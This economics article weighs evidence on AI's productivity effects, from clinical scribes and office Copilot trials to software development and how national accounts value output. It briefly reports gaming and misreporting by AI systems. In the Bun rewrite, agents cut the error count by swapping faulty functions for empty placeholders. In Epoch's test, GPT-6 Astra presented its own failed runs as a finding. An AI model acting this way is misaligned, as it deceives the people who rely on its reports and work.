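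The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the treatment, but at randomly assigned times. In three waves over 24 weeks, 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants started using a scribe, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*).

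Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the combined score for exhaustion and disengagement among users of AI scribes fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a 95 per cent range of 0.25 to 0.62. The share with high work exhaustion dropped from 56.1 to 35.4 per cent. Professional fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points, which missed the trial's threshold for significance. The threshold was stricter than usual because the trial had two main outcomes.

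Clinicians in Wisconsin spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes. Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall by about 30 minutes a day, but that result depended on a few extreme observations. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3 per cent, the fall shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and could have been due to chance.

Participants in both trials knew when they had a scribe, and in Wisconsin they had to be willing to use one. Some of the improvement in questionnaire scores may therefore reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The time records come from computer logs, so they are less open to this problem.

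### Half an extra visit a week

In the largest of these studies, which was not randomised, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five US academic medical centres with 6,772 who did not. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, a fall of about 10 per cent, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic health record overall.

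Both figures are per eight hours of scheduled patient time. The Mass General Brigham press release *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* calls them daily reductions, which is right only for a clinician who sees patients eight hours a day. A clinician with 20 patient hours a week would save about 40 minutes a week on documentation and about 34 minutes a week on record-keeping overall.

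Scribe users also had 0.49 more visits a week than expected, or 1.7 per cent. Visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week for clinicians who got a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 for the rest, so the gain reflects a smaller decline. None of the centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits gained one visit a week and saved 27 minutes of documentation, but only 32 per cent used it that much, and they may have been the people it suited best.

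Visit counts also don't capture savings on staff. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of Wisconsin clinicians using remote human scribes has dropped from 250 to 35, cutting costs by $4.4 million. The savings raise the clinics' value added but lower the scribing companies', so if the scribes worked in the United States, GDP doesn't rise until they find other work.

### Too few minutes to explain the relief

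A clinic that judged AI scribes by visits alone would see a gain of under 2 per cent and might cancel the contract, but it might well renew if it asked its staff how exhausted they were. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-centre study, said in the Mass General Brigham release that the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Her study did not measure burnout, so she was comparing its time savings with other researchers' burnout surveys. The UCLA trial supports her more directly, because it measured both time and burnout in the same doctors and found similar relief from burnout with and without a clear time saving.

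One explanation is that scribes reduce mental effort. A doctor who no longer has to remember each conversation until evening may feel less tired, even if checking the scribe's draft takes as long as typing a note. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) is consistent with this. Of 252 doctors surveyed at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 86.5 per cent thought the scribe saved them time, but their estimates of the time saved had no clear relationship with the change in their logs.

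People who like a tool may credit it with benefits it didn't produce. A pilot study, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found that heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. Burnout did not change significantly. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), a randomised comparison of two scribes, found lower burnout scores with both products but little change in after-hours work. Everyone in that trial had a scribe, so it cannot show how much burnout would have fallen without one.

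The same problem affects *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled the burnout studies and found that the likely range of effects in a new setting includes zero. The two trials with control periods make some relief likely, but they cover about 300 clinicians over a few months.

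If the relief lasts, it could affect the official figures only indirectly. Fewer doctors might resign, or clinics might be able to hire them for less because the work is less burdensome. The second effect would be a compensating wage differential, which has also been proposed for Japanese nurses.

### Whether the notes are right

Doctors in the UCLA trial said that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. There was one mild safety incident. In Wisconsin, a language model graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. That average is compatible with the UCLA result because it can include a few notes that omit an allergy. A language model may also overlook the kinds of mistake that another language model makes.

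Doctors are supposed to catch these errors. In the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors left 80 to 90 per cent of the AI's text unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the doctors checked them hurriedly. Outsiders have trouble finding out which is true. GAO points to a shortage of independent studies and to tools that do not keep the recordings needed to check a note.

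Patients may gain from a doctor who looks at them instead of a screen. Those interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more attentive and more open to discussion, a gain in dignity that doesn't appear in billing records. But the researchers invited 856 patients and interviewed only 20, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this was. Patients also give up some privacy when a company's software records them, though under 10 per cent declined at UCLA and only 22 people did in the whole Wisconsin trial.

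### Higher bills

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analysed 1.2 million visits at UCSF. Doctors with an AI scribe had 0.80 more visits and billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week. They also billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit, after adjustment for the length of the visit and the patient's other illnesses. Longer visits or sicker patients are therefore a less likely explanation for the increase per visit, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether doctors provided more services or coded the same ones more fully.

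Aslim and colleagues report a much larger effect, a rise of about 21 per cent in monthly work RVUs. The numbers in their July 2026 draft don't quite fit together, because the increase they give (35 work RVUs on an average of 226.8) is only 15 per cent. They also find five or six more visits a month and three more at levels 4 and 5. Even six extra level 5 visits and three upgrades from level 3 to level 5 would add only about 21 work RVUs:

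(6 × 2.80) + (3 × 1.50) = 21.3

The rest would have to come from something else, such as procedures or visits that moved from level 4 to level 5.

The draft argues that the gains reflect care that doctors delivered, since a fuller note lets a clinic bill for complexity that it used to leave out. This may be a good defence against a charge of upcoding, or billing for more than the visit justified, but it is a poor argument that productivity rose. If doctors handled equally complex cases last year and billed too little for them, the amount of care has not grown.

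Some evidence suggests that coding has become more accurate. In Wisconsin, diagnosis codes matched the notes better when an AI scribe had written the notes, with an average score of 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written by people. But these codes record what is wrong with the patient, not the level of the office visit, which is a separate judgement.

Trilliant Health found that the share of existing patients' visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that adopted scribes. The analysis had no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and the billing rules changed partway through. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher coding to sicker patients and the new rules. Its main figure, a 5 per cent rise in the average complexity of hospital cases, is weak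 evidence about the outpatient clinics in these studies. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that aggressive coding added at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending over three years. That estimate is not specific to scribes, and hospitals and insurers both have money at stake.

### When a deflator removes the false gain

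Suppose a clinic's doctors see 1,000 patients a year. In the second year they use an AI scribe, but the patients have the same conditions and get the same care in the same number of hours. The fuller notes move 200 visits from billing level 3 to level 4, which pays $30 more per visit. The $30 is invented, but it falls within the $10 to $40 range that Trilliant Health uses as an illustration.

| | Before the scribe | With the scribe |
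|---|---|---|
| Level 3 visits, at $90 | 600 | 400 |
| Level 4 visits, at $120 | 400 | 600 |
| Revenue | $102,000 | $108,000 |
| Revenue per visit | $102 | $108 |

A price index that follows the fee for each billing code shows no inflation, because both fees are unchanged, so real output and labour productivity appear to rise by 5.9 per cent. An index that follows the cost of treating the same patient for the same condition rises by 5.9 per cent, and real output stays at $102,000.

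Dividing revenue by visits would give statisticians the correct second index here, but it would not work in every case. If the 200 patients had been sicker and had received longer visits, this method would miss the increase in care. Statisticians need information about patients' conditions and treatment that does not depend on how detailed the notes are.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began cutting many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the records clearly justified them. If insurers did this to exactly the 200 upgraded visits, the false gain would disappear. If they instead cut every fee by 5.6 per cent, the clinic's revenue would return to $102,000, but a price index based on billing codes would also fall by 5.6 per cent, so the accounts would still show real output rising by 5.9 per cent.

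## Time saved by office workers in South Korea and the British civil service

Researchers studying AI scribes could check doctors' impressions against computer logs. Most office work leaves no comparable record, so studies of it depend on workers' own reports of the time they save. A survey in South Korea and three evaluations in the British civil service all found that people thought AI saved them time. It is much less clear whether their employers got more work done as a result.

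### The Korean survey

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025. Suh and Oh work at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, which paid for the research. After weighting the answers to match the Korean workforce by occupation, age and gender, they estimated that 51.8 per cent of workers had used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their job, and 37.4 per cent had done so in the previous week.

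Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly time each one took. Among those who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, it fell by 1.4 per cent. About half of users saved almost nothing, while a few saved more than 20 per cent. Problem-solving and data analysis sped up the most, by 11.8 per cent, but ten of the 156 tasks took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints.

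To find out whether workers produced more with AI, Suh and Oh asked them to rate their current output against a score of 100 for their output before AI. Workers who saved more time did not report larger increases in output, which they would have done if they had spent that time on more of the same work. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

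A regression that adjusts for age, education, occupation and other differences gives the same result. Each 1 per cent of time saved is associated with no change in output, with a 95 per cent range of about −0.3 to +0.3 per cent. If workers had used all their saved time to produce more, the estimate would be about 1 per cent.

However, AI could have changed output even though the correlation was zero. If every user had produced 10 per cent more, regardless of how much time they saved, the correlation would still be zero. Puzzlingly, 36.1 per cent of users said their output had fallen. Many of them blamed their inexperience with AI, but some may have understood "output volume" to mean how much work they were given.

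Suh and Oh returned to the survey with Yoon in a June 2026 note, *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), and reported that some groups did turn saved time into output. For each 1 per cent of time saved, output rose by 1.0 percentage point more for self-employed people than for employees, and by 0.7 points more for professionals than for clerks. Their explanation is that people produce more when they control their own work and keep the proceeds.

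That is plausible, but these figures are only differences between groups. In the same regression, the baseline employee's output falls by about 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of time saved, although this could be due to chance. The output of an otherwise similar self-employed person would rise by only about 0.3 per cent.

Suh and colleagues also estimate that AI could have raised Korean output by at most 1.0 per cent if workers had used all their saved time productively. They present this as the part of the 3.9 per cent GDP growth between late 2022 and mid-2025 that AI could in theory account for. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* instead adds it to the 3.9 per cent, as if GDP could have grown by 4.9 per cent.

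### Leisure on the job

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took their saved time mainly as leisure on the job. They asked people for their total hours at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and counted the difference as leisure. Among AI users, leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work.

This is less than the time savings would imply. For a user who spends 40 hours a week at work and is active for 36 of them, a 3.8 per cent saving frees about 82 minutes, but 1.3 per cent of 40 hours is only 31 minutes. The figures would be consistent if the 1.3 points covered all workers, who saved 1.4 per cent on average. Otherwise, users spent more than half of the saved time on something else, perhaps other tasks or going home earlier.

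The method also counts all inactive time as leisure, but a clerk who finishes a report at noon and waits until four for her manager's approval may not enjoy those four hours. Suh and colleagues suggest that saved time may turn into waiting if the rest of the process stays the same. In a 2024 business survey, only 9.6 per cent of Korean firms used AI, far below the share of workers who do. This suggests that many people use it on their own initiative within unchanged procedures.

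Suh and Oh explain why a worker might choose leisure using a model in which people value income, free time and fulfilling work. A salaried employee with a fixed quota gains little by exceeding it. They expect this effect to be strongest among people whose willingness to work responds little to pay. In the June regression, however, people whose willingness to work responds more to pay turned less of their saved time into output. The June note also describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that supports the general idea better. Professional illustrators produced better work in a given time with AI, but many then stopped sooner, and some finished with worse pictures.

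AI users who saved more time tended to report slightly larger gains in job satisfaction. Suh and Oh asked users how AI had changed their satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5. Holding output constant, a time saving of 3.8 per cent was associated with a gain of about 0.15 points.

AI can also change how people feel about their jobs by changing which tasks fill their day. Respondents said which tasks gave them a sense of achievement, and the share of time spent on those tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. About 70 per cent of a typical user's time savings came from a single task, so the effect on fulfilment depended heavily on whether that task was dull. Relatively few workers clearly gained both time and fulfilment.

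### Three British evaluations

Between October and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers its own 1,000 licences in more detail. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) adds a large comparison group.

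| Study | Answers | Comparison group | Time saved | Measure of output or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh | 5,512 workers, including non-users | None for time savings | 3.8% of users' working time | Workers' own rating of output |
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 users | None | 26 minutes a day | Users' opinions |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries | Five non-users, in observed tasks only | −0.6 to +1.3 hours per task | Blind marking of work by 11 people |
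| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day | Workers' own rating of quality |

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey question that offered ranges from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes. Only 36 per cent of licence holders replied, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who replied, 2 per cent had never used it, whereas about 20 per cent of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the people who did not reply saved nothing, the average across all licence holders would be about nine minutes.

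At the Department for Business and Trade, staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Unlike the other evaluations, this one counted all the time spent on a task as lost if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This correction changed the estimate for generating images from 1.5 hours saved per task to half an hour lost.

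Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of diary entries gives a saving of roughly 4.6 hours a week per respondent before the correction and 2 hours after it. The correction may undervalue new tasks, since a summary that nobody would have written without Copilot can still be useful.

The department found no robust evidence that these savings improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But these findings can't show that productivity stayed flat, because productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it and none from before the pilot.

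The figure of 19 minutes saved a day at the Department for Work and Pensions is an average of estimates for eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30 per cent of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour, so neither number seems a reliable estimate of the total time saved.

The estimate also depends on how the department adjusted for differences between users and non-users. It was 10 to 12 minutes before the department adjusted for people's interest in AI, and 19 minutes after. The department measured that interest after people had started using Copilot, and using it may have changed how interested they were.

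Among users who saved time, 89 per cent said they spent it on other work, and about 60 per cent on improving quality or on planning. This is hard to reconcile with the Korean finding about leisure, but people may be reluctant to tell their employer that they rested. Some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade did mention taking a lunchtime walk. The Government Digital Service could not identify how people used the time.

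Users at the Department for Work and Pensions also scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction, and 65 per cent of users said that Copilot made them feel more fulfilled. But most users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so they may have been more satisfied to begin with.

### Whether workers know how much time they saved

All these figures could be wrong if people misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. Doctors' estimates of the time AI scribes saved them had no clear relationship with their computer logs, and software developers have also misjudged their own speed. Many British respondents also had a reason to give high estimates because they wanted to keep their AI licences.

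The Department for Business and Trade tried to check the diaries by watching 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
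| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The department takes this as a sign that bias had little effect on the diaries. That seems too generous, because each average comes from only two or three people and the Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which data analysis was faster with Copilot. Copilot users also saved almost eight minutes on the slides but made far more mistakes, which would take time to correct.

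Suh and Oh tried to reduce errors by asking about specific tasks instead of asking for one overall estimate. They also found larger time savings in occupations that a separate index rates as more exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with more of the work. This pattern somewhat supports the estimates, although people in those jobs may also report larger savings because they expect AI to help them.

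Random errors in the answers could also have hidden a real link between time saved and output, because they push a correlation towards zero. But if workers had turned all their saved time into output, more than two-thirds of the variation in reported savings would have to be error for the regression to give a figure of 0.3 or less. Enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to have hidden the link, since people who exaggerated both their time savings and their output would have created a positive correlation.

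Suh and colleagues warn that the output figures are also self-reported, and compare them with official data. Between late 2022 and late 2025, Korean industries that used more AI did not show faster productivity growth relative to their earlier trends (correlation −0.10). The comparison covers fewer than 20 industries, so it would probably miss an effect of 1 per cent.

### Four uses of a saved hour

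Suppose the time saving is real. An office worker writes one report an hour, or 40 a week, and AI lets her write the same 40 in 39 hours. She works for a private firm that sells each report for £30. Another worker does the same job for £20 an hour in a government department, which gives its reports away. The AI is free, and wages are each employer's only cost.

The table gives labour productivity in pounds of real output per hour. For the department, it shows productivity both when statisticians value output at cost and when they count reports at their original cost of £20 each.

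| Use of the hour | Private firm | Department, output at cost | Department, reports counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| More output: 41 reports in 40 hours | 30.75 | 20.00 | 20.50 |
| Better output: 40 better reports in 40 hours | 30.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Rest: 40 reports in 40 paid hours | 30.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Fewer paid hours: 40 reports in 39 hours | 30.77 | 20.00 | 20.51 |

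As at the island's school, output per hour never changes when statisticians value the department's output at cost.

The private firm's figure rises if the firm cuts the worker's paid time by an hour. It doesn't change if she spends the hour resting at work, because official counts of hours normally include short breaks. If she uses the hour to improve the reports, the figure stays at £30 unless statisticians adjust for quality. Even if customers pay more for the better reports, a price index that isn't adjusted for quality counts the increase as inflation.

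### Adjusting public services for quality

British statisticians have spent two decades trying to measure what public services achieve. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* recounts that in 2003 the National Statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson to examine how the national accounts measured government output. Atkinson's 2005 report recommended counting services where possible and adjusting the counts for quality, based on how much the service itself contributed to the result people want. For a school, that contribution is what pupils learn because of the teaching.

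Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week and gets 90 per cent of them right. Staff use AI to save time on letters and spend it checking claims, and accuracy rises to 92 per cent. If statisticians adjust output in proportion to accuracy, measured output rises by 2.2 per cent, although the office still decides 1,000 claims a week. Measured output would fall if staff let AI's mistakes through and accuracy dropped. This is a risk, since 22 per cent of respondents at the Department for Business and Trade had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact.

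In March 2025 the UK Statistics Authority published a new review, which the Chancellor of the Exchequer had commissioned in 2023. It keeps Atkinson's principles. Statisticians commonly weight each service by its cost, but the review allows them to use another weight where there is a clear case that it better reflects the service's value.

AI could change how much each service counts in measured output. Suppose the benefits office spends £50 on each claim and £500 on each appeal, so an appeal counts as ten claims. If AI halves the cost of an appeal, each appeal will count as only five claims once statisticians update the weights, even though it matters as much as before to the person appealing.

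The UK Statistics Authority mentions AI and automation as opportunities to transform public services. But quality adjustment works best for services that people receive directly, and the Copilot trials mostly involved internal office work. The Department for Work and Pensions gave licences only to central office staff, excluding its Jobcentres. A better briefing for a minister does not appear in any count of benefit decisions. It may eventually improve a service, but by then nobody could trace the improvement to Copilot.

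Coyle and Poquiz say that even in health and education, efforts to measure quality have often focused on outputs, although AI's benefits are more likely to appear in outcomes. The effect may also be too small to detect. If British public servants saved 1.4 per cent of their time, as Korean workers did on average, and used all of it to improve services, other changes could easily obscure the gain.

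## AI in software development

Software development leaves a much fuller record than most office work because programmers' tools log every line they write and every change they make to a shared program. At some companies, AI has multiplied the number of lines and changes. Experiments that time programmers on real tasks have found far smaller effects, and neither kind of evidence measures what the software is worth.

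### What programmers can count

The easiest thing to count is the length of the source code, the text that programmers write, but a programmer can improve a program by replacing 300 tangled lines with 50 clear ones. Companies also count merged changes, which are edits accepted into the shared program. A merged change has at least passed some kind of check, though a programmer can split one edit into ten. Companies count completed tasks too, but a task can take anywhere from ten minutes to a month.

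The value of a program depends on who uses it and for what, how often it fails, and how much work it takes to maintain. Badly written code may run well at first but need expensive repairs over the next five years. A market price would reflect some of this, but companies write a lot of software for their own use and never sell it. Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is usually free.

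Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that the measured gain from AI depends on what an employer counts. An employer that counts documents or rewritten code may see a large gain, because AI produces both easily. Their argument is mainly theoretical, but software is an obvious place to apply it.

### The 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI. The main tools were the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

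The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Doing the work hardly changed their view, and afterwards they thought AI had cut the time by 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a range of 2 to 39 per cent, as METR (2026) restates in a February update. Their later estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points. Perhaps working with AI felt faster because it took less effort, much as doctors with AI scribes felt relief that could not be explained from their computer logs.

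The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and the developers knew their projects unusually well. It may also have missed some of the tasks where AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

### Why the follow-up trial failed

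In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
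| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15 per cent of the developer's time overall. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

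Unfinished tasks can have the same effect. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If people abandon the hardest of these, the average time without AI looks too short. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble reporting how long a task took.

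METR concludes that AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against the common online claim that the follow-up proved an 18 per cent gain. That figure comes from ten people, and its range includes a slowdown. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high estimate and does not present the result as a best guess.

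People who turn down $50 an hour because they would have to work without AI must value it, though they may value the easier work more than any extra output. Some participants also said that with AI they wrote more tests or documentation, or code of a different quality, so even an accurate measure of time would have compared somewhat different products.

### Faster work on less important things

For more recent estimates, researchers have to rely on programmers' own reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. To measure speed, it asked how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. It asked separately about value to the respondent's team or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

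AI's effect on how fast people work can differ from its effect on the value of what they produce, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week with AI. She completes essential work that would have taken her 50 hours without it, and builds data dashboards that would have taken another 70. She has done 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so her speed has tripled. But without AI, she would have spent all 40 hours on essential work and built no dashboards. If the dashboards are worth only as much to her team as 10 hours of essential work, her week's output is worth 60 hours of essential work instead of 40, or 1.5 times as much.

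Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so both results could be right, but the mismatch gives little reason to trust the survey. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the trial were about their own speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded to the survey.

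The survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29 per cent of salary. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries. An employee's answer also may not match the tools' value at work, since most of any extra output belongs to the employer.

### Forty-five times as much code

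Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) highlighted the filing's figure for the share of the company's code that Claude writes. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the version amended in early November, according to which Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September. Engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as they had on average in 2024.

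Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, so there is little reason to doubt the count. It shows that Anthropic's engineers work very differently from two years ago and spend far less of their effort writing code, but it does not measure how much of the code is in use, how much replaced other code, or how much was needed only to test the rest. Because the figure is per engineer, it also leaves out the cost of the computing Claude uses.

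If writing code no longer limits a company's output, producing more code adds little. In June, *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reported a podcast interview in which Fiona Fung, who manages two of Anthropic's product teams, said that coding was "no longer the bottleneck". Anthropic's engineers were then reportedly shipping eight times as much code per quarter. This multiple and the later one may have different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show that output per engineer grew more than fivefold over the summer. Deciding what to build and checking that it works still take time, and neither adds lines of code.

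Anthropic has trouble turning its counts into a measure of progress. According to Europa Press, the company warns investors that its data on the pace of development arrive late, and that it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until afterwards.

### A million new lines for the same program

Rewriting Bun, a popular set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, produced a huge amount of code but left users with almost the same product. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents for most of that time and used an unreleased model from Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025.

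The rewrite added more than a million lines of code. The agents added over 250,000 lines in one hour on the first day, but none of the first draft worked. They then had to fix about 16,000 errors that prevented the code from running. At first, some agents lowered the error count by replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, which made the program do less. Sumner corrected this by changing the agents' instructions.

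Unlike most software projects, Bun has a detailed definition of the finished product. Its existing test suite makes about a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. The rewrite was ready when it passed these tests on all six types of computer that Bun supports. The old and new versions therefore do much the same things, which makes the rewrite better evidence of a real saving than a count of lines of code.

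The rewrite in Rust was meant to prevent a type of memory fault that causes crashes, which Rust can often detect before a program runs. In a note reposted on bubbles.town, Sumner says that the finished code fixed several memory leaks, made the program 3 to 8 megabytes smaller and left its speed the same or better. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the new version in June and started 10 per cent faster on Linux, but Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was running the unreleased version. This confirms that the rewrite went into use, but showing that it is more reliable would require comparing crashes and repair work over many months.

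The value of the rewrite is also hard to measure. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to do it by hand, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. But Sumner had ruled out a manual rewrite and planned to enforce stricter rules for writing Zig instead. The benefit is therefore the improvement over what Bun would have been under those rules, and valuing the rewrite at a year of the team's pay could greatly overstate it.

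### Marking AI like an employee

Experts can judge quality directly, as a manager would. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results against the standard it expects of its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

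In the next round, Hong tested six models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

A score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI has done 65 per cent of the job. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague would have published a false result unless they noticed the error and repeated the experiment, in which case using the AI might have saved no time.

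Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores because an employee still has to check and repair any work that falls short, so much of the saving comes only when AI meets the full standard. That seems right for a research group with a reputation to protect, but a rough draft can be valuable where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot.

The averages also exclude a simple chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the October round because AI could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, its scores will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The test covers one small organisation, and much of it concerns research and design. In October the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones, so an average across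 all of Epoch's work may slightly understate their programming ability.

### How the accounts value in-house software

When a company writes a program for its own use and expects to use it for more than a year, statisticians count it as investment in the national accounts. Nobody buys the program, so they usually estimate its value from its cost. They multiply the number of programmers by their pay and by the share of their time spent creating software, then add other costs such as equipment and bought-in services. They rarely know what the software does or how well it works.

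Suppose an insurer's programmers spend 2,000 hours, at £50 an hour, writing a program to handle claims. The accounts record an investment of £100,000. The next year the insurer needs a similar program for another line of insurance. With AI, the programmers write it in 1,000 hours, which costs £50,000 in pay and £10,000 in AI fees. Recorded investment falls to £60,000, even though the new program is as useful as the first.

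The deflator could correct the apparent fall in investment, but it is commonly an index of input costs. If programmers' pay and the price of AI stay the same, that index doesn't change, so investment still appears to have fallen after adjusting for prices. A corrected deflator would track the cost of producing the same program, which has dropped by 40 per cent.

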